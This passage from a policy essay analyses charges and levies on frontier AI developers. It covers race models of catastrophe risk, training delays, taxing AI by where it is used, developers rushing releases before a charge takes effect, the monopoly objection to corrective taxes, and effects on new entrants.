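Gan (2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Gan assumes racing laboratories devote half their computing power to this, take 18 months to finish, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

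If a common rule held all three laboratories to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one laboratory adopted that pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the common rule, much less than the two-thirds in the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. The fractions differ partly because the laboratory in Gan's model still has two rivals and partly because the models treat speed and safety differently. Neither fraction is a forecast, but in both models a charge on one developer reduces the risk somewhat.

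One of Gan's cases works like a levy, although the paper does not model one either. In this case, each laboratory counts all the losses that its own speed could impose on the others through a catastrophe, as it would under a charge equal to those losses. The risk would then be 33%, still far above 6%. Most of the remaining gap comes from competition for customers. A month's head start wins business from rivals, which benefits the laboratory but not the industry, so the laboratory still values speed too highly even when it accounts for those losses.

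Gan's equations imply that a charge would have to equal about 2.7% of a laboratory's expected payoff for each month that extra research saves it. For a payoff of $100 billion, that is $2.7 billion a month, of which $2.5 billion offsets the competition for customers. A charge that also covered harm to the public could be large enough without a separate adjustment for the race, provided the public stood to lose at least ten times as much as the laboratories. That ratio is plausible for a catastrophe but not for everyday errors.

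Racing can also cancel part of the benefit of better safety work. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same pace, but they would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. A levy that gave fixed discounts for particular precautions could have the same side effect. A charge on all the remaining risk would be better, because it would rise if the developer sped up. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each choose its own pace.

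These results depend on assumptions about the danger as well as the race. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the common rule cuts the risk to 4%, so the benefit of acting together falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

### A six-week delay

Postponing one training run may do little to delay dangerous AI capabilities. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

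The number is also small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland writes that if this waiting period applied throughout the final stretch of AI development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A charge on the early internal use of new models might therefore slow development more than a charge that only made a company postpone one training run.

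How far a country can slow its developers depends on their lead. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models trail American ones by six to 12 months. A levy that delayed every American developer by three months would leave most of the lead over China, but a levy on only one developer could put it behind its American rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

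Governments can race each other too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which countries publicly support responsible AI but weaken or postpone rules because each wants to lead. It calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and questions whether doing so would make a country much more secure. In the two-developer game, a government whose domestic company earned 3 while a foreign one earned 14 would face heavy pressure to repeal the levy.

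### Charging by place of use

A company can respond to a national levy by moving its work or its profits. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to run their computers in whichever country has the lowest rates. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign owner of AI systems that books more of its profit elsewhere as the host country raises its tax rate.

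Customers are harder to move than developers, so a country can tax AI systems that people use within its borders, wherever they were trained. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose works this way. It would treat domestic and foreign developers alike, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters.

Suppose each developer in the game earns half its profit in the home country and half abroad, and can release early in one market but not the other. The table shows how the outcome changes with the charge the home country chooses.

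| What the home country charges for | Home developer's profit | Foreign developer's profit | Early releases that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | Both developers', everywhere |
| Early release by the home developer | 3 | 14 | The foreign developer's, everywhere |
| Early release to customers at home | 8 | 8 | Both developers', abroad only |
| Early release anywhere, by any developer that sells at home | 10 | 10 | None |

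In the third row, a charge above 2 is enough, because only half the profit is at stake in the home market. Both developers wait at home and earn 5 each, but they race abroad and earn another 3 each. The charge protects the home country from mistakes that harm a system's own users. It does little against a criminal who uses the system abroad to attack a hospital at home, and it cannot protect against danger from training in another country.

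In the last row, paying the levy is a condition of access to the home market. With a charge of 5, the foreign developer can earn 10 by waiting, 9 by releasing early and paying, or 7 by releasing early and abandoning that market, so it waits. But if the home country supplied less than about 29% of the developer's profit, the developer would earn more by releasing early and leaving. The United States or the European Union might have a large enough market to impose this condition alone, but a small country would need allies.

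Such a charge would also need an assessor who could judge releases abroad, and other governments might retaliate. Lancieri points out in *AI regulation* that countries and companies use AI rules strategically to protect their own interests. If several countries charged for the same danger, each would have to credit what the developer had already paid elsewhere, or the total charge would exceed the expected harm.

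Efforts to tax multinational profits suggest how difficult an agreement would be. Under a plan from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the largest companies would have to share part of their taxable profit among the countries where their customers are. That part is a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. A company with $100 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit would share $5 billion, so a country with a tenth of its sales could tax $500 million of that profit. The plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections. A companion plan for a minimum tax of 15% is going ahead, but without American multinationals, which include most of the companies that a levy on AI would need to reach.

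One country can impose a charge on use without agreement from others. But this works poorly for published model weights, because nobody sells the copies that people run on their own machines. A charge for publishing weights would need agreement between countries, because developers could otherwise publish from wherever the charge was lowest.

### Releasing before the charge begins

Developers can also avoid a charge by acting before it starts. Suppose a company plans to release a system in July, after tests that will reduce the expected harm to outsiders from $60 million to $20 million. It could release the untested system in March, but would earn $10 million less because the product would be less reliable, so it prefers July. In January the government announces a release charge equal to expected harm, starting on 1 April. Releasing in March would now lose the company $10 million in profit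 but avoid a $20 million charge. It therefore releases in March, and the expected harm is $60 million instead of the $20 million it would have been without the levy.

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called a similar effect the "green paradox". An oil producer that expects taxes on fuel to rise steeply has a reason to sell more oil now. A climate policy can then speed up the emissions it was meant to reduce. Oil is limited, so selling more now leaves less to sell later, whereas a developer that releases one AI model early can still release another. But a developer can't release a model it hasn't trained, so a short notice period gives it less time to get models ready for release before the tax starts.

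The table compares ways to prevent the rush. Costs include the $10 million of lost profit from an early release.

| Design of the charge | Cost of a March release | Cost of a July release | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $10m | $0 | July |
| Starts in April, new releases only | $10m | $20m | March |
| Starts at once | $70m | $20m | July |
| Starts in April, but also covers systems already released | $70m | $20m | July |
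| Starts at once at a flat $60m, then falls to $20m in July | $70m | $20m | July |

The simplest way to stop developers from rushing out releases before a tax starts is to apply it immediately, but a government may need months to hire assessors. The government could instead tax every release from the day of the announcement and calculate the amount later. A developer would then know that rushing would not avoid the tax, although it would not know exactly how much it owed.

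Charging for systems already released has a similar effect if the law covers only those released since the announcement. Covering earlier releases would raise money but could not deter them, and it would make developers fear other surprise charges. A monthly charge for the risk of running a system, however, must include older systems. Otherwise, a developer would have a reason to release early and then keep an old, less safe model in use for as long as possible.

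A charge that falls over time rewards waiting even if nobody has yet assessed individual systems. It only works if the high rate starts immediately, since a developer can avoid a high rate that begins in April by releasing in March. It also delays safe systems as well as dangerous ones, so it makes more sense as a stopgap while the regulator prepares assessments. A charge that started low and rose steeply would repeat Sinn's problem by encouraging developers to release early.

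A recurring charge on every system in use creates much less of a rush, because a company that releases a system in March still has to pay the charge from April onwards. New York's yearly assessments should not cause a rush, because they do not depend on when a company releases a model.

### When a developer already restricts its sales

A corrective tax equal to the external harm can cut sales too far when the developer has few competitors. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already sells less than a competitive industry would, because selling less keeps its price high.

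Suppose a developer with no competitors can sell q million monthly subscriptions at a price of $20 − q. Each subscription costs $4 to supply and causes $4 of expected harm to others. Society does best at 12 million subscriptions, where the price equals the full cost of $8. The monopolist sells only 8 million, at $12 each. If it must pay a levy of $4 per subscription, it sells 6 million at $14, and society's monthly loss relative to the best outcome rises from $8 million to $18 million. With harm this small, society would gain more from lower prices than from a levy.

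Buchanan's objection weakens as the harm grows. If each subscription caused $14 of expected harm, the best number of subscriptions would be 2 million. A $14 charge would reduce the monopolist's sales from 8 million to 1 million, which is too few, but it would still cut society's loss from $18 million to $0.5 million. A $12 charge would bring sales to exactly 2 million. The objection is also weaker where several developers compete hard on price, as they do for many uses of AI. It does not affect the reward that a charge on assessed harm gives for precautions.

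### Who pays, and who can enter

Competition also affects who bears the cost. The monopolist in the example raises its price by $2 in response to a $4 charge, so customers and shareholders each bear half the charge on every subscription it still sells. In a competitive market where every subscription costs $4 to supply, the price would rise from $4 to $8, and customers would bear the whole charge. The higher price still discourages risky use, but it may be unfair to customers who have no safer alternative.

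A fixed release charge avoids Buchanan's problem after release because it does not affect how widely a developer sells its system. The monopolist would keep its price at $12, earning $64 million a month, and its customers would gain another $32 million in value beyond what they pay. But the charge can still prevent a release that society would want. If the system had only one month of use ahead, a charge between $64 million and $96 million would stop the release even though its benefit exceeded the charge.

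A fixed release charge is more likely to shut out small companies than large ones. A $50 million charge costs an established developer with 50 million users $1 per user, but it costs an entrant with 1 million users $50 per user. The entrant also owes the full charge if its system fails. If it has a one-in-five chance of success, it must earn $250 million from the system when it succeeds just to recover the charge on average. With a charge of $1 per user, both companies would pay the same rate, and the entrant would pay little if its system failed.

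Shutting out the entrant is right if its system carries $50 million of release risk, however small the company is. But if most of the risk is running risk, a fixed charge makes it harder for small systems to compete with large ones.

Fewer developers might also mean a slower race. In Gan's calculations, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan reports that a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, announced by UChicago Harris (2026), finds that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability. The winner is then more likely to be a highly capable team that has no need to take risks. A release charge that kept out careful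 entrants could also leave the race to less careful companies with more money.
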